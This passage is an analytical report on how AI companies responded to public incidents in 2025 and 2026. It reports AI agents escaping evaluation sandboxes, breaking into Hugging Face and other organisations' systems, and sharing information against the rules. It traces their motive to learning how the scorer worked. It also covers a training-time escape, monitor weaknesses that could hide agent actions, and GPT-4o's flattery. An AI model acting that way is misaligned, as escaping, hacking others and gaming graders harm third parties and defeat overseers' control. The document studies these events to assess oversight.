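Incident reviews could provide another sign. After each incident, a reviewer could ask who had noticed the problem beforehand and whether they had told anyone. If four in five had spoken up before October but only two in five afterwards, that would be direct evidence of silence, although it would take many incidents to rule out chance. The answers would be reliable only if staff could admit to keeping quiet without getting into trouble.

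An anonymous survey could ask employees about fear directly, and would be most useful if the company had asked the same questions before the dismissals. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI might also hear about it in interviews, but one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

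Staff may also have stopped talking to outsiders because they don't know what the rules allow. The researchers' letter describes both this uncertainty and a fear of punishment, and Engadget quotes their worry that employees are "now unclear on where they stand". If OpenAI published precise rules and contact with outside safety groups soon recovered, uncertainty was probably the main cause. Fear of punishment would be the better explanation if staff understood the new rules and still avoided contact they permitted.

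## AI developers after public incidents

Users can see a chatbot's bad behavior without an insider's help. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each reversed a decision within weeks of outside complaints or questions, and each reversal addressed exactly what people had objected to.

### Two quick corrections

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Users posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. Because only three days had passed, these posts were probably the main cause. The withdrawal was also easy, since OpenAI could restore an older version.

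Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update in three days. On May 2, the company explained that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its automated tests and user trials looked good, and it had no test for flattery. It promised to add one and to let doubts like the testers' block a launch even when test results were good.

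The change to the model seems to have lasted. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. These are OpenAI's own figures. Its promise about testers is harder to check, because outsiders seldom hear of a launch that a tester delayed. Users don't always push for caution. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people missed it.

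Reuters reported on August 14, 2025, that leaked internal rules at Meta allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had deleted those passages before the article was published, after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. The reporter's questions almost certainly caused the deletion, since Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

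The correction was narrow at first. Meta said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it didn't release the new text. Two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta had kept its stricter approach for at least five months. But by then a senator had opened an inquiry and Meta was about to face a trial over child safety in New Mexico, so the later steps are weaker evidence of the article's effect.

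### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving agents exercises in closed computer environments. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests reached the internet, and on July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers, looking for anything that would help them pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that shared information when they should have been working alone. About 700 of them joined the attack.

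OpenAI had another warning after an internal team noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May. According to *OpenAI missed warning signs before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how much the agents had been communicating. For about six weeks, therefore, the company had much of the information it needed, even without counting the two employees' emails about poor monitoring.

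OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's own security alerts flagged unusual activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public post, and that staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. If this account is right, OpenAI would have found agents loose in its own network even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, though the public post probably made the connection to Hugging Face easier.

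### What changed afterwards

In the table, "announced" means that a company has said it did or would do something, or that the press has reported it. "Documented" means that the company has described what it did in some detail, and "checked" means that outsiders examined evidence themselves. The last two correspond roughly to steps four and five on the ladder of evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Event or change | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
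|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI admits that its agents were responsible | Checked | Notices sent to more than 100 organisations by October |
| July | OpenAI deactivates the research model behind most of the attack | Announced | No sign of its return |
| By August 18 | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Documented | Over |
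| August 18 | Largest planned training run on hold | Announced | Restarted on August 28 |
| August 18 | Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluations for stronger models | Documented | In force by OpenAI's account; fixes to known weaknesses not publicly verified |
| August 26 | Reports by OpenAI and by METR with Redwood | Checked in part | Published |
| September 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for embedded evaluators | Announced | OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16 |
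| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again | Documented | Ended on October 1 |
| September 28 | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced | Outsiders testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| September 29 | OpenAI and five other companies sign the White House accord | Announced | Voluntary |

#### The pauses

The pauses are the most surprising entries because they delayed OpenAI's work while its rivals could keep working. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was in addition to these restrictions. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing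 power needed for the work it monitors.

These are larger sacrifices than an employer makes by fitting a guardrail after bad press. But they were temporary, and OpenAI decided when to end them. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. No outsider has published a check of which work stopped or for how long.

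OpenAI paused training a second time after a model in training used a configuration error on September 20 to gain limited access to the internet. It then set teams of agents to look for other ways out, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that none of the routes was one that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That conclusion doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and by July OpenAI's agents had shown that they could exploit difficult ones.

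OpenAI disclosed the pause within days of starting it, but resumed training on October 1 and didn't announce this until October 23. To a competitor or regulator relying on public statements, the pause appeared to last three times as long as it did. Constantin reports that a letter from House Democrats dated October 29 still asked the company to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place.

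OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That would justify holding back a model even without a scandal. But in late June OpenAI had let an evaluation continue after an alert about its agents, so the same test result might not have stopped a release before July.

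### What METR could check

METR and Redwood's report is the strongest outside evidence about the breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

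In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were after the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already had an answer but predicted that the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's August post also describes this. Keeping answer keys off the internet would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

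The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, how OpenAI had run its own inquiry, or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

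Payment rules don't remove all the pressure on METR. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has when it investigates a plane crash, by law if necessary.

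METR has said that a fuller inquiry would take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions it would cover, such as whether the agents had learned the behaviour in particular training runs and whether the company's countermeasures would work. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did in July much more thoroughly than whether OpenAI is now safer.

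### Who revealed the incidents

If the scandal made OpenAI more open, it should have revealed more of its later incidents before anyone else did. The record is mixed.

| Incident | Who made it public first | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model gets round its limits and posts work on GitHub | OpenAI, in July | Described it in a post on safety |
| July breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on July 16 | Admitted its role on July 21, a day after making the connection |
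| Use of accounts at four other services | OpenAI, on July 28 | Found them while reviewing the breach |
| Probing of Hugging Face in May | OpenAI in August for one stolen credential; an outside researcher in September for the rest | Said that it had disclosed the event |
| Activity at RubyGems | Outside researchers | Learned of its role from them, according to insiders |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Reuters, in September | Confirmed it; some staff had known for weeks |
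| September escape during training | OpenAI, in September | Announced it within days |

OpenAI was first in three of the seven cases, outsiders were first in three, and the May probing is split between them. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent the site oddly formatted files. The Straits Times reports that this went beyond OpenAI's earlier description. He and other researchers found no evidence that the attempt got into the site's systems.

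The seven incidents in the table are probably a small part of the total. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If each notice concerned a separate incident, the table would cover less than 7 percent of them. Several organisations may have shared one incident, but the public can't tell. The private notices are an improvement for the organisations involved, but they also show that a count of public disclosures is a poor measure of the total.

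The scandal also prompted people to look for other incidents, and researchers who had seen the traces that OpenAI's agents left at Hugging Face knew what to search for. The share of incidents that outsiders revealed could therefore have risen even as OpenAI became more candid. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) take a harsher view in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that a company left to police itself shares what it wants and hides the rest. They list further incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and quote Altman's reply to complaints about the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

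Pressure to disclose began immediately. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published its report about a month later. The company had already promised the report when Delangue posted his demands, so they can have affected only its contents or timing.

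### A test on a known case

On October 29, OpenAI said it had replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI says it believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

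The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. In August the company wrote that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitor may now be good at catching such behaviour in general, but the replay doesn't prove it. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that the replay was the company's own reconstruction, with no independent validation published. Even if OpenAI hadn't tuned the monitor, a system that catches only a small share of escapes could still succeed once.

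An alert also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. Staff had an alert on June 27 and let the evaluation run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In the replay, they would have paused it about an hour after the escape. But people follow such a rule only while false alarms are rare, and replaying one real escape can't measure how often they occur. If the system checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert in one of every thousand, staff will have ten false alarms a day and will soon expect the next alert to be false.

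Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The system relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and in July the agents often wrote that their actions were not allowed. The Stack reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A system that would have caught the July agents could therefore miss the same behavior in Astra.

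The September escape is better evidence that practice had changed, because nobody could have tuned the monitors on it in advance. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the earlier incident, the agents had regained internet access on July 8, and OpenAI's security alert came 11 days later. However, the September escape is only one case, reported by the company, and OpenAI's account would not include an escape that the monitors missed.

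Outsiders also can't tell whether any test like the one in July still runs without monitors. The August rule applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the October account, as Diario TI describes it, monitoring covers all work by models at the level of GPT-6 Astra and above, and most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The two descriptions can both be true, because the August rule covered only work with tools.

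To settle these doubts, outsiders could plant misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen, at times the designers didn't know about, and count both misses and false alarms. Even if the monitors caught all of 30 planted cases, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

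### Disclosures at other companies

OpenAI's scandal changed what other companies disclosed. Anthropic announced on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches affected three organisations and dated back as far as April. Sabin writes that Meta also said, in the weeks after the attack, that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests.

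The dates make spillover likely. Anthropic's breaches had begun before the attack on Hugging Face, so the new disclosures reflect a higher reporting rate and don't mean that its models became more dangerous in July. Counting the breaches by disclosure date would make Anthropic's safety appear to collapse just after its rival's scandal, although the company had probably only searched its old logs.

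Anthropic is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how the scandal affected OpenAI's openness or safety practices. The scandal probably made both companies more open, and Anthropic also paused some evaluations that summer to add monitoring.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a great idea" the same day. OpenAI's scandal may have contributed to Anthropic's pledge, which then prompted OpenAI's own.

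But outside access was growing months before the breach. METR (2026) was working inside Anthropic by March, and described the exercise as useful practice for embedding evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The September pledges extended this trend by promising lasting access.

### What would have happened anyway

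Some of the obvious rival explanations for OpenAI's changes are partly effects of the scandal. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation into the breach, Sabin reports, and officials in other states asked the company to preserve documents. The investigation would not have happened without the scandal, so treating it as a separate cause would understate the scandal's effect. The subpoena came after the August 18 changes, so it can't explain them.

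More capable models are a separate cause. Anthropic's breaches in the spring suggest that several developers had agents that could get out of tests, so a serious incident was likely in 2026 even without this one. OpenAI had also begun to adapt. In July, it wrote that checking a model's actions one at a time no longer worked for tasks lasting hours or days, and that it was starting to consider whole sequences of actions. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an employee who was pleased that the company had taken down a popular internal system for more testing, even though this slowed its own work. The post appeared in the week of OpenAI's admission, but the company had probably decided to take the system down before then.

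OpenAI's own safety rules also gave it reason to apply its strictest security to Astra, regardless of the Hugging Face incident, once it concluded that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. But OpenAI may have judged that threshold more cautiously than it would have in June, because its agents had just broken into another firm.

The White House accord is the best alternative explanation for the November agreements with outside assessors. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord. But Altman had backed embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing, which suggests the accord turned an existing promise into contracts. The accord was also partly a reaction to public fear about AI, which the breach had added to.

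The answers in the last column below are for a hypothetical case in which OpenAI discovered the breach but the public never heard about it. They are judgements, because they can't be drawn from any comparison company.

| Change at OpenAI | Likeliest main cause | Without the publicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency limits and the first training pause | The breach, and Astra's abilities | Probably, perhaps for a shorter time |
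| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | The Critical threshold | Very probably |
| Monitoring of tests on models like GPT-5.6 Sol | The breach | Probably, but later or less completely |
| Second training pause | The September escape | Probably, if the new monitors were running |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | More likely than not |
| Detailed public report and METR's investigation | Publicity | Probably not |
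| Agreements with outside assessors | Anthropic's pledge and the accord | Perhaps, on a later date |

Publicity probably had its largest effect on what OpenAI told outsiders. The closest comparison is the German wiki incident, which OpenAI kept quiet about until Reuters had the story. Publicity's effect on monitoring is less certain. Finding its agents inside another firm's servers gave OpenAI a strong reason to monitor them better even without publicity, but it had learned of unauthorised internet access in May and kept running similar tests. The July attack was far more serious than anything staff had noticed in May, so fear of what the agents could do may have been enough to prompt better monitoring. If it wasn't, publicity was a large part of the reason OpenAI had the monitors that caught the September escape.
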